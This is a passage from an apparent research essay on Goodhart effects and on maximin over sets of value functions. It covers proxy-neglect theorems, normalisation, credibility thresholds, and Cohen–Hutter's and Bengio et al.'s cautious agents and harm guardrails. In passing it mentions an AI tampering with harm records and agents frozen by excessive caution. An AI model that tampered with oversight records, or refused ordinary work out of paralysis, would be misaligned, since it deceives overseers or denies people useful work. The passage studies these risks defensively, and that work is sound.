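- The proxy is continuous, rises strictly in some of the features and ignores the rest.

If optimising the proxy leads to a final state, every ignored feature is at its lowest level there. As in the planner's case, if an ignored feature were any higher, cutting it would free resources for one that the proxy mentions.

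The theorem also covers sets. Suppose every member rises strictly in the same features and ignores the rest. Let plan q have at least as much of each mentioned feature as plan p, and more of at least one. If v is a member that gives q its lowest score, then

floor(q) = v(q) > v(p) ≥ floor(p)

So the floor also rises strictly in the mentioned features. It doesn't depend on the others, since no member's score does. This makes the floor a proxy of the kind the theorem describes, and maximising it drives every omitted feature to its lowest level. Land would still get nothing if the planner added thousands of functions of health and schooling to her set, as long as they all rise strictly in both.

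The members can depend on different features, as long as each one rises strictly in at least one of its features and falls in none. The optimiser can then cut land slightly and use what this frees to raise all of the members' features a little, which raises every member's score. For example, if the set contains only √x and √y, land still ends at zero.

The outcome changes if any member includes land. In a set with the three members √x, √y and √z, each member is a very poor proxy, because optimising it alone puts all 12 units into one area, for a true value of 1.155. But the maximin plan for all three is (4, 4, 4), the best possible plan. Adding only √z to the planner's original set has the same effect. A plan with a floor above 2 would have to put more than 4 units into land, leaving less than 8 for health and schooling, and its score under the member w = 0.5 would then be below 2.

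The theorem also doesn't apply if cutting the ignored feature frees no resources. If nobody can sell the town's open land or build on it, the planner has nothing to gain by neglecting it. The theorem can also fail if the members' scores level off.

A designer can check for such omissions by varying each feature of a plan alone and seeing whether any member's score changes. If none does, and the feature competes for resources with something that does affect their scores, the optimiser is likely to reduce it as far as possible. The designer doesn't need to know the true value to run this check, but does have to think of the feature. Showing the maximin plan to the people affected before anyone carries it out may help find features the designer missed. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, observes that people are much better at saying afterwards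 that a robot shouldn't have crushed the vase than at listing in advance everything it should avoid. Similarly, people may object to a budget with a zero next to "open land" even if they wouldn't have thought to list open land beforehand.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps every unmentioned feature at its starting level. If its proxy correctly values the other features given those levels, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value. Under this rule, the planner leaves land at 3 units and her maximin plan becomes (4.5, 4.5, 3), with a true value of 1.992, very close to the maximum of 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to tell a robot to leave alone a large and unknown collection of things.

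### When the result is worse than doing nothing

Driving a feature to its lowest level isn't always harmful, since the feature may not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for a condition that guarantees harm. They illustrate it with a recommender system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. In their simulations, when the system optimises a proxy made of any two of the four, the true value always ends up below its starting level.

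Their condition is that, for any level of true value, the states that reach this level and satisfy the resource limit form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it infeasible or bad. They prove that compactness holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can push the true value below any chosen level, provided the ignored features can fall far enough.

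Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the ignored features may not be able to fall far enough to make the outcome worse than the start. In his example, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can be negative. Optimising the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Compactness holds whether the start is (3, 3) or (2, 2), but this result is worse than the first and better than the second.

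Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every true value that has a lower limit. Neth rescales the true value in the same example to lie between 0 and 1, without changing how it ranks any states. Compactness then fails, yet the proxy does the same kind of damage. I find this objection convincing, since whether a plan is worse than the status quo shouldn't depend on such a rescaling. The condition also doesn't fit the planner's case. It ignores the minimum levels of the features, so it concerns states with negative amounts of land, for which her square roots aren't defined.

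Neth proposes two replacements. For a set, "unmentioned" has to mean that no member mentions the feature.

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lowest level.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature is above its lowest level at the start, and every feasible state that puts it at its lowest level is worse than the start.

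Optimising the proxy misses the best outcome if Minimal Balance holds, and gives a worse outcome than doing nothing if Actual Balance holds. The planner's problem meets both conditions, because her best plan has 4 units of land and no plan without land has a true value above 1.633, less than the starting 1.732. So if every member of a set ignores land and rises strictly in health and schooling, the maximin plan is worse than the start, whatever the weights. If the town had started at (2, 2, 2), with a true value of 1.414, Actual Balance would fail. The plan (6, 6, 0) would then be an improvement, though still not the best available.

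Both conditions concern where optimisation ends, and the true value can rise before then. If the planner first divides her 3 unspent units between health and schooling, the true value rises from 1.732 to 1.992. It then falls as she takes money from land, but stays above its starting value until only about 0.1 units of land are left. This early rise is one reason to consider stopping before optimisation is complete.

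Neth also measures the loss from optimising a proxy in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest achievable true value minus the true value of the plan that the proxy selects, which for the planner is 2 − 1.633 = 0.367. Learning the true value and optimising it would be worthwhile for her if doing so used up less than 0.367 of that value. *Actual proxy loss* is the true value of the status quo minus that of the plan, which is 1.732 − 1.633 = 0.099.

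### How far the true value can fall below the floor

The floor can still provide a guarantee when the true value V is outside the set. Suppose some member u overstates V by at most e on every feasible plan, so that u(p) ≤ V(p) + e. The floor is never higher than u(p), so for every feasible plan

V(p) ≥ u(p) − e ≥ floor(p) − e

The maximin plan's true value is therefore at least its floor minus e. If V is in the set, e is zero and this becomes the original guarantee. Understatement of any size leaves the bound unchanged.

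For the planner, the member w = 0.5 overstates the true value by

(√x + √y)/6 − √z/3

The overstatement is largest when land gets nothing and the other two areas share the money equally. At (6, 6, 0) it equals 0.816, so the bound is 2.449 − 0.816 = 1.633. This is exactly the plan's true value, so the bound is tight. The optimiser has chosen the feasible plan on which this member is most wrong, because moving money from land to health and schooling raises both the floor and the overstatement.

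Other members give weaker bounds. The member w = 0.7 overstates the true value by up to 1.270, at (12, 0, 0), so it guarantees only 1.179. The designer can use whichever member has the smallest e.

The set was still useful. Optimising w = 0.7 alone gives a true value of 1.516, while using the set gives 1.633, which reduces the loss relative to the starting value from 0.216 to 0.099. All of this gain comes from a better balance between health and schooling, where the members disagree. The set does not correct the land error, which every member shares.

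If the floor matches the true value at the start, as it does for the planner, the bound guarantees an improvement whenever the floor rises by more than e. Her floor rises by 0.717, which is less than e (0.816), so the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement in her case.

A designer usually won't know e, but can calculate how much weight an omitted feature would need for the plan to do harm. Suppose the true value gives land a weight of c and divides the rest equally between health and schooling. The plan (6, 6, 0) is then worth 2.449(1 − c), while the start is worth 1.732 for any c. The plan is an improvement only if c is below about 0.29. The planner could ask townspeople whether open land might make up 29% or more of what they care about in the budget, which is easier to answer than whether she has forgotten anything.

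The bound also holds if a different member limits the error on each plan. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a 2019 post by Abram Demski, made a similar point about vetoes, saying that people's actual preferences needn't be in the collection as long as at least one model in it rejects each plan they would reject. For example, the cube root of √x · √y · √z isn't a mixture of √x, √y and √z, but it is never below the lowest of the three. If it were the true value, a set containing those three functions would still guarantee the floor.

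Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy can be close to the true value on nearly all states and still lead a sufficiently powerful optimiser to the worst possible one. This holds however strict the tolerance for error and however small the share of states allowed to exceed it. To construct such a proxy, they add a thin spike to the true value at the worst state. They concede that the spike isn't natural, and they don't estimate how often training would produce anything like it.

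Their railway example shows when a set would help. An agent controls two switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. If the agent maximises a single proxy that scores the first three settings correctly but the crash at 1, it will cause the crash. A second member could score the crash correctly but the third setting at 1. The lowest scores for the four settings would then be 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, so maximin would choose the best setting even though both members are wrong. If both members scored the crash at 1, maximin would choose the crash.

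*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a related limit for learned rewards. Suppose the true reward lies outside the class of functions a system can learn, at an average squared error of ε from that class. For every learner, some such reward forces a loss of order √(Cε), where C limits how poorly the data may cover the situations that matter. More data reduces another part of the loss but not this one. The proof may need more misspecified situations as the data grow, so it doesn't show that a learner must keep failing on one fixed problem.

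### Demski and Armstrong on mixtures of imperfect values

Armstrong and Demski debated whether representing uncertainty about values can defeat Goodhart's law. They mainly discussed averaging over value functions, but much of the argument also applies to worst-case optimisation.

In the post on the closest unblocked strategy, Armstrong proposes giving a system a best guess at people's values and an honest account of how wrong the guess may be. In one example, a robot loses 1 point for each turn before it reaches its goal and 100 for running over a baby. Told nothing else, it crushes the vases in its way. If it is also told that people value about one in six kinds of object, each a tenth as much as a baby, it chooses a longer route that risks only two objects, with an expected score of about −12.3. Armstrong claims that no Goodhart problem remains if designers properly account for all their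 uncertainty, but concedes that some human uncertainty may not fit into the system's model.

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, replies that averaging several slightly wrong functions produces another slightly wrong function. The average may withstand more optimisation, but Demski sees no reason to expect that it won't eventually fail. Even if the true value is among the candidates, an optimiser may sacrifice it to score higher on the others. Without further assumptions, the true value is guaranteed some influence only if it has more than half the total weight. Demski also questions whether the true value is among the candidates (realizability), and whether people have a true utility function at all.

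Maximin avoids one of these problems when the true value is in the set. A plan's worst-case score over the set can't then exceed its score under the true value, so high scores under the other values can't make up for a low score under the true one. But the maximin plan is also the best plan for the least favourable mixture, so Demski's objection to mixtures still applies whenever the true value is outside the set.

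Armstrong replied in the comments, agreeing that the method needs realizability. He proposed guaranteeing it by defining a person's values as whatever a specified process produces from observations of them and some normative assumptions. The set then contains the correct values by definition, provided it is large enough to contain every possible output. Demski answered that planning for non-realizability would be more robust, partly because a large enough set may be impractical and partly because people don't exactly have utility functions. I find Demski's argument stronger, because people may not endorse the process's output as a standard for judging plans, even if the set is guaranteed to contain it.

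Armstrong's other reply is that Demski's threshold of one half assumes that the true value is roughly linear in resources. With diminishing returns, losing a key feature can cause steep losses, so keeping even a little of it greatly raises the optimiser's score. Suppose the planner averages the three square roots with weights of 0.45 for health, 0.45 for schooling and only 0.1 for land. Her best plan is then about (5.86, 5.86, 0.29), with a true value of 1.792. That is better than the start, even though land has less than a third of its correct weight. With constant returns, land would get nothing at that weight.

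In an earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), Armstrong worked through a larger case. People care about 5 known variables and about 100 of another 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. If it maximises the average of the 5 known variables, it ignores all the others. If it instead treats the true value as the lowest of the 105 that matter, it raises the unknown variables too. Some of these take 40 times as many resources to raise, and the agent neglects them when there are only a few. Once there are about 40, people almost certainly care about at least one, so the agent has to raise all 1,005 variables.

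However, diminishing returns protect only the variables on the list. If the planner's land has a weight of zero, it gets nothing, however steep the losses would be. Armstrong notes in the 2018 post that someone had to supply the list of 1,000 variables and specify that more of each is never worse. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) lists four conditions under which people needn't unduly fear Goodhart effects. One is that the ideal reward function is among the candidates and carries no penalty in probability, which Armstrong considers the hardest of the four to ensure. By 2021, the two sides were close on the point that matters most for sets. Armstrong wrote that the Goodhart problem "will always remain if we miss some of the key variables".

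## Keeping implausible members from deciding the plan

A designer who fears that the set leaves out the true value can add more members. This works well if one of them fills the gap, as √z did for open land. But maximin doesn't weight members by credibility, so a function that someone added just in case has as much influence as one the whole town endorses, and more if its scores are lower.

Suppose the planner adds the function 0.1√y to her original set, in case only schooling matters. The weight on √y is at least 0.3 in every original member, so a plan's value under the new function is never higher than under any of them. Maximin therefore maximises 0.1√y alone, and the plan moves from (6, 6, 0) to (0, 12, 0). The true value falls from 1.633 to 1.155.

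If the planner adds √y instead, the plan stays at (6, 6, 0), because it scores 2.449 on √y, the same as on the other members, and adding a member can't raise any other plan's lowest score. Yet √y and 0.1√y rank every pair of plans the same way. Two people who each maximised one of these functions would make identical choices, so the planner couldn't tell from their choices which version to write down.

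The extra member c√y damages the plan when its multiplier c is small. Any c up to 0.3 leads to the plan (0, 12, 0). At c = 0.5 the plan is about (0.91, 11.09, 0), and from c = 1 upwards the extra member has no effect. Averaging over the set has the opposite weakness, because a function with very large values dominates the average.

### Comparing one member's scores with another's

To find a plan's floor, the planner has to treat 0.245 on one function as worse than 2.449 on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this a *level comparison*. Economists study such comparisons to judge whether one person is worse off than another, and the same mathematics applies if members of the set take the place of people.

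Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe what happens without such comparisons. If stretching or shifting any one person's scale must never change the verdict, the only continuous rankings that favour a change whenever everyone gains are dictatorships, which follow one person's score and ignore the rest. If all the scales must stretch together, more rankings become possible. Those that also treat everyone alike always follow the score at one fixed rank, such as the second lowest or, in maximin, the lowest. So the designer doesn't need a natural unit of value, because multiplying every member's scores by ten leaves maximin's choice unchanged. The members' scores do need a common scale, since multiplying only one member's scores can change that choice.

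In the welfare setting, a low number may be a good reason to give someone priority, because it can mean that they are badly off, but in a set of hypotheses about value it may only reflect how someone happened to write the function.

A *normalisation* is a rule for putting functions on a common scale. Several are available to the planner, and they lead to different plans:

| What the planner does with 0.1√y | Maximin plan | True value |
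|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | (0, 12, 0) | 1.155 |
| Adds a constant so that the start scores 1.732 | (1.72, 10.28, 0) | 1.506 |
| Rescales every member so that feasible scores run from 0 to 1 | (3.64, 8.36, 0) | 1.600 |
| Multiplies it so that the start scores 1.732 | (6, 6, 0) | 1.633 |

Adding a constant gives the start the same value under every member, but each improvement in schooling still counts for a tenth as much under the new member as under √y. Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 assumes that the decision matters equally under every member. On that scale, (6, 6, 0) gets only 71% of the best achievable score under √y, which pulls the plan towards schooling. Adding a terrible option that nobody would choose can also change which plan wins, because it can stretch one member's range and so raise that member's rescaled scores for everything else. The last method assumes that the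 start has the same value under every member, and that spending nothing does too.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two other reference points for their lava-avoiding robot besides the starting state. One was the average of the features seen in training, and the other adjusted for the total reward available. The training average worked best, which they attributed to the similarity between the training and test worlds. They expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

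Philosophers have the same difficulty when they are unsure which moral theory is correct. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends scaling each theory's scores to have the same variance, on the grounds that this treats the theories most equally. *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), also favours this method and discusses whether to measure the variance over the options at hand or over all possible decisions. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory under consideration. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a related search for a principled method and concedes that "in a certain sense, this work failed".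 Giving every member of a set equal influence is also a doubtful aim when some members may be nonsense.

A more concrete option is to measure every member in the same physical units. For each member, the planner can find the equal budget (t, t, t) that the member ranks equal to the plan, then use t as the score. Both √y and 0.1√y give t = y, so the multiplier no longer affects the score. Blackorby and Bossert's result doesn't rule this out, because the method uses extra information about how each member ranks the plan against a series of reference plans.

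The choice of reference plans still matters. If the set contains only √x and √y, equal reference budgets lead to (6, 6, 0), while reference budgets that give health twice as much as schooling lead to (8, 4, 0). The designer should therefore choose reference plans that the people affected regard as a fair baseline, and report them along with the set.

### Removing a member to see whether the plan moves

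Once the scores are comparable, the designer can look for members with too much influence by solving the problem, deleting a binding member and solving it again. Deleting 0.1√y changes the plan from (0, 12, 0) to (6, 6, 0) and raises the highest floor from 0.346 to 2.449, so this one function determined the whole plan. Deleting √y has no effect.

Deleting one member may not reveal its influence if a similar member remains. If the set also contained 0.11√y, deleting 0.1√y alone would leave the plan at (0, 12, 0). The designer should therefore also delete members in groups, such as every function that ignores health. The test is worth repeating when prices or options change.

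The test measures influence, though, and a member's influence may be justified. When the planner's set includes √z, deleting √z moves the plan from (4, 4, 4) to (6, 6, 0). The floor rises from 2 to 2.449, but the true value falls from 2 to 1.633. Few townspeople would accept open land as the only standard for judging a budget, so √z also looks implausible. A program that automatically deleted implausible, influential members would remove √z, the only member that protects open land.

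Ranking plans by their second-lowest score has the same drawback. Suppose the list holds w = 0.3, w = 0.7 and one more function. Maximising the second-lowest score gives (6, 6, 0) whether the extra function is 0.1√y or √z, so the rule discards the useful warning along with the useless one.

The reason for including √z is that it represents a concern people have that no other member covers, whereas 0.1√y only rescales √y. The planner can also account for that concern without the extreme function √z. If she gives land a weight between 0.2 and 0.4 in every member, and divides the remaining weight between health and schooling as before, maximin still chooses (4, 4, 4). She would then have to defend the range of weights for land, but townspeople may accept it more easily than a function that depends only on land.

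### Credibility thresholds

A more systematic method is to give every member a probability and drop the least probable ones. When the members are hypotheses about how the world works, there are two versions of this method. One adds hypotheses to the set in order from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a chosen share, β. The other keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that hypothesis and all the more probable ones.

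Suppose five hypotheses have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. With β = 0.9, the first version keeps the top three, which add up to 0.95. With α = 0.1, the second version also keeps the top three. It excludes the fourth because 0.04 is less than a tenth of 0.99, the sum of the top four.

Both depend on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. If someone splits the third one into fifteen variants with a probability of 0.01 each, the α version drops them all. The β version keeps the top two, the one at 0.04 and an arbitrary seven of the sixteen at 0.01. A threshold also creates a sudden jump. If 0.1√y sits just above the cutoff, the planner spends everything on schooling, and if it sits just below, she splits the money equally. (Charging members a penalty that grows with their implausibility would smooth out this jump.)

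### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) analyse the β version. Their idealised agent earns rewards between 0 and 1 in an environment it does not fully know. It starts with a countable list of world-models, each with a positive probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes. At each step, it takes models in decreasing order of probability until their total probability exceeds β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models.

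Such an agent is reluctant to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs and estimates how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

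The proofs assume that the list of world-models includes the true environment, that the list of mentor-models includes the mentor's policy, and that the true rewards never fall below some positive number. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's policy is eventually worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the chance of deferring falls towards zero.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that the class of models is rich enough to include some that can detect it. Let q be the starting probability of a particular model that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

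1 − (1 − β)/q

The proof depends on that strange model. Until E happens, it makes the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can lower its probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, any policy that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or leaves the choice to the mentor.

This is a strong argument for keeping some far-fetched members. The protection comes from taking seriously the possibility that rewards will stop forever after E, even though nobody has reason to believe they will. It works even if the designers never thought of E or could not define it.

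The same protection blocks welcome events, because the theorem applies equally to a first disaster and a first cure for a disease. It can also require extreme pessimism. If q is one in 100,000 and the designer wants a 95% guarantee, β has to be at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that it helps to have the mentor choose actions for a period before the agent takes over, because this can raise the probability of the true model. They don't offer a practical algorithm for large classes of models.

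### Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the α version to decide when to block an action. They motivate it with a committee whose members have different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of the risk, the correct member may be outnumbered and the average may be too low, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

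Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the method takes the highest estimate over those that pass the threshold. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the starting probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory passes the threshold at every step. The highest estimate among the theories that pass is then never below the true risk. This holds even if the data change over time or depend on the agent's earlier actions. For independent data, they prove that after enough observations the designer can instead use the single theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm.

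The method was tested on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever's average reward depended on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones. If a reward went above a set level, the machine exploded and the episode ended. An episode lasted at most 25 steps. A guardrail blocked any lever whose estimated risk was above a chosen limit.

With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the risk over all the theories, sometimes worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both.

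A 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005 here, because there are 1,024 possible patterns, all equally probable at the start. Guardrails with higher values overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. When an action's true risk was one half, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated it. The experiment therefore gives little support for relaxing the threshold in the hope that estimates will stay cautious for riskier actions.

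### Using these thresholds for values

Both guarantees assume realizability, because the truth has to have a positive probability at the start. A threshold can keep the true hypothesis in a set but can't put it there. Bengio and colleagues note that if the truth is missing and the data are independent, the probabilities concentrate on the theories whose overall predictions are closest to it. A theory like that could still be badly wrong about a rare harm. (Infra-Bayesian methods try to avoid this assumption by putting a prior over sets of hypotheses.)

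World-models usually predict different observations, so evidence tends to separate them. But several value functions often fit the same behaviour equally well, and their relative probabilities then never change. For value functions, the threshold therefore depends mainly on the probabilities the designer chose at the start.

Bengio and colleagues discuss two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the recording works, both fit the data equally well, however much data there is. A low enough probability threshold keeps both theories. If the correct one also counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can then avoid the first act of tampering. A stricter threshold might drop the correct theory only because its starting probability was lower.

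When the members are values, a designer should hesitate to drop one just because its probability is small. Better reasons to drop it are that the people affected have considered the concern behind it and rejected that concern, or that another member already covers it.

### When caution becomes paralysis

Critics of maximin often say that it stops a system from doing anything. The lever experiment shows that this can happen, and Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

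In the planner's example, all her original members score the start at 1.732, so a plan beats the start only if every member scores it higher. If she adds a function that scores the start at 1.732 and every other plan lower, she will never change the budget. The function might represent one townsperson who dislikes change, and no amount of support for a new clinic would outweigh it.

Paralysis isn't inevitable, though. The planner's original set leads her to change the budget because its members agree that more health and schooling would be good. Cohen and Hutter's agent can even do better than its mentor. In one example, heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

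Doing nothing is also a poor fallback if the present situation is bad or getting worse. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the system can hand the decision to a person when no plan passes. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and also suggest using a mentor to limit it. This requires a mentor who can recognise a good unfamiliar plan and has time to consider it.

### Sets that widen with the stakes

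A fixed threshold applies equally to trivial and grave decisions. The economist Brian Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes a set whose width depends on what is at stake. In his main example, a regional governor approves a factory because experts put the chance of fumes reaching nearby farms at no more than 1 in 100,000. The governor then hesitates over a plan to grow genetically modified maize. The chance of pollen reaching other farms is the same, and so is the ratio of benefit to damage, but both the benefits and the possible damage are a thousand times greater.

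Hill argues that this is reasonable because a more important decision calls for more confidence in the beliefs behind it. He illustrates this with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. A small bet pays $10,000 if a ball drawn from the urn is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. A large bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand.

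If the governor uses only what is certain, the worst-case chance of red is 1%, and the large bet has an expected loss of $100,000. Under ordinary maximin with that fixed set, the governor also rejects the small bet, which has an expected loss of $100. But a governor who trusts the advisers for the smaller decision would value the small bet at $9,989.90 and accept it, while still refusing the large one.

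Hill represents these attitudes with two components. A *confidence ranking* is a series of nested credal sets. Larger sets contain more possible probabilities and so support fewer firm conclusions. A *cautiousness coefficient* is a function that assigns a set from the series to each level of stakes, and higher stakes never get a smaller set. Hill then applies maximin to the chosen set. In the version he studies in most detail, an option's stakes depend on its worst possible consequence.

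Hill's rule differs from ordinary maximin mainly in how choices can change with the stakes. Suppose someone would rather lose $12.50 for certain than take a bet that might lose $50. Both rules require them to make the same choice when all the amounts are twenty times larger. But Hill's rule also allows someone who avoids the large bet to accept the small one, which ordinary maximin does not. Hill proves that his rule follows from a short list of conditions on preferences, including this one on how choices change with the stakes.

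The approach only requires the designer to put the sets in order, which takes less information than assigning a probability to every hypothesis. It also separates disagreement about the confidence ranking from disagreement about how much confidence to require at given stakes. Hill proves that if two people share the same ranking, the one who uses larger sets is more averse to uncertainty. In *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, Hill (2019) adds the principle that someone who receives new information should keep the beliefs held with more confidence and give up only those held with less.

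Hill's sets contain probabilities, but a designer could nest sets of value functions in the same way. The planner might use her original set to divide this year's 3 unspent units, and switch to a wider set that includes √z before she takes money from open land. But the stakes of a plan depend on how bad its outcome could be, and the value functions disagree about that. If the planner measured the stakes with her original set, selling all the land would look harmless, and she would never switch to the wider set. She needs a measure that doesn't rely on those functions, such as how much the plan changes or whether the town could undo it. Hill notes that irreversible consequences raise the stakes. Next year's council can move money back from schooling to health, but it may not be able to recover a meadow once someone has built on it.

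## Penalising distance from the set instead of fixing a hard edge

A credibility threshold still gives the set an edge, and moving that edge slightly can change the whole plan. Some economists replace the edge with a penalty. They imagine an opponent who looks for the worst case and can choose almost any value, but whose penalty grows as the choice moves further from what the decision-maker believes. The opponent is only a device for calculating a cautious score.

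### Hansen and Sargent's entropy penalty

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, consider someone who has one probability model of the world, q, and fears that it is wrong in ways they can't describe. The opponent may replace q with another distribution p, at a price proportional to the *relative entropy* of p from q:

R(p‖q) = the sum over states s of p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

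This is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they move apart. An option's score is the lowest total the opponent can reach, counting the price:

min over p of {expected value under p + λR(p‖q)} = −λ log(expected value under q of exp(−u/λ))

Here u is the option's value in each state, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for distance from the set. A smaller λ lets the opponent move further from the set for the same penalty, which makes the score more cautious.

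Suppose the planner could put a clinic by the river, where it is worth 2 if the river stays within its banks and 0 if it floods. Her model gives a flood a 10% chance, so the expected value is 1.8. With λ = 1, the opponent raises that chance to about 45%, which lowers the expected value to 1.098. The penalty adds 0.408, for a score of 1.506. A hillside clinic worth 1.55 whatever the river does would now be better.

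The opponent's best reply multiplies the probability of each state by exp(−u/λ) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, which shifts probability towards bad outcomes. Hansen and Sargent cite a description of this shift as a statistical version of Murphy's law. But if the planner's model assigns an earthquake zero probability, the opponent can't give it a positive one, because the relative entropy would be infinite.

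A designer can also cap the relative entropy instead of penalising it. In the clinic example, a cap of 0.408 leads to the same 45% chance of a flood. Under a cap, the designer is again using maximin, this time over every distribution within the limit. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates several such games to the maximin theory of Gilboa and Schmeidler. The main practical difference is that a penalty has the same weight for every option, while the weight that would enforce a given cap varies with the option.

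### A criterion for sets of models that are all wrong

The planner may have several models of the river and trust none of them completely. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for this case. It calls models *structured* if they have a scientific or other substantive motivation, such as the climate models a policymaker consults. A forerunner, *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, uses the term for models with few parameters, chosen on prior grounds. All other distributions are *unstructured*. They represent ways the structured models could be wrong, though nobody has a reason to believe any particular one of them.

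If Q is the set of structured models, the criterion scores an option f by

V(f) = min over all p of {expected value of f under p + min over q in Q of c(p, q)}

The function c measures the distance of p from q. The opponent pays nothing for a structured model, and pays for any other distribution according to its distance from the nearest one. When c is λ times relative entropy, the opponent can choose q first and then p, so the score is the lowest of the single-model scores:

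V(f) = min over q in Q of −λ log(expected value under q of exp(−u/λ))

The planner therefore never has to list the unstructured models. Suppose she has two models of the river, with flood chances of 10% and 20%. Ordinary maximin uses the second and gives the riverside clinic 1.6, which beats the hillside's 1.55. At λ = 1, the opponent raises the flood chance to 65%, which lowers the riverside clinic's penalised score to 1.177, and the hillside wins. The riverside score is 1.567 at λ = 10 and 1.597 at λ = 100, and it approaches 1.6 as λ grows. When λ is infinite, the opponent can't leave Q, and the criterion becomes maximin over Q.

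This limit gives ordinary maximin an awkward interpretation, in which the people who use it either know that the truth is in their set or are what Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call neutral about misspecification. Neutral users face the possibility that every model is wrong but don't let it affect their choices. On this interpretation, maximin protects against not knowing which model in the set is right, but not against the possibility that none is.

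### What the axioms require

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from conditions on two rankings. The *dominance ranking* contains the comparisons a person could defend to others on the strength of the models, and it may leave some pairs unranked. The second ranking governs actual choices, so it has to cover every pair. In plain words, the main axioms are:

- *Consistency.* Choices follow the dominance ranking wherever it gives a verdict.
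- *Caution.* Unless the dominance ranking puts an uncertain option at least as high as a sure one, the person takes the sure one.
- *Objective coherence.* If every structured model makes it certain that two options will turn out the same, the dominance ranking treats them as equal.
- *Subjective coherence.* Take what an option would be worth if a given model were correct. The person turns the option down in favour of any sure outcome better than that amount, whatever the option, exactly when the model is structured or a mixture of structured models.
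- *Monotonicity.* Removing models from the set never overturns a verdict of the dominance ranking.
- *Separability.* If one option is at least as good as another in the light of each structured model taken alone, it is at least as good for the whole set.

A technical axiom also rules out certain jumps as the models vary. These axioms, together with some standard conditions on each ranking, hold exactly when a person's choices follow the criterion for some utility function and some distance c. The caution axiom produces the minimum over structured models. Without it, a person could combine the single-model scores in a less extreme way, for example by averaging them.

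One of the standard conditions shows how the rule differs from maximin. Suppose the planner is choosing between two lotteries. One gives her the riverside clinic with some probability, the other gives her the hillside clinic with the same probability, and both give the same fixed outcome otherwise. Under the condition, changing the fixed outcome never reverses her choice, but changing the shared probability of getting a clinic may.

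In the single-model case with λ = 1, her choice does depend on the probability of getting a clinic. She prefers the hillside when she is sure to get one. If the probability is only 10%, and the outcome is otherwise worth 0, she prefers the riverside, whose lottery scores 0.178 against 0.155 for the hillside. The smaller stakes leave the opponent less to gain from distorting the model, while the penalty for doing so is unchanged. So a fixed λ makes people more cautious when more is at stake, much as Hill's widening sets do. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if the probability is never allowed to affect such comparisons, the criterion reduces to maximin over Q.

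### What changes when the members are values

All these sets contain probability models, not value functions. The difference matters because the opponent in the 2025 criterion can choose from every distribution over an agreed list of states, and there is no equivalent source of alternative value functions.

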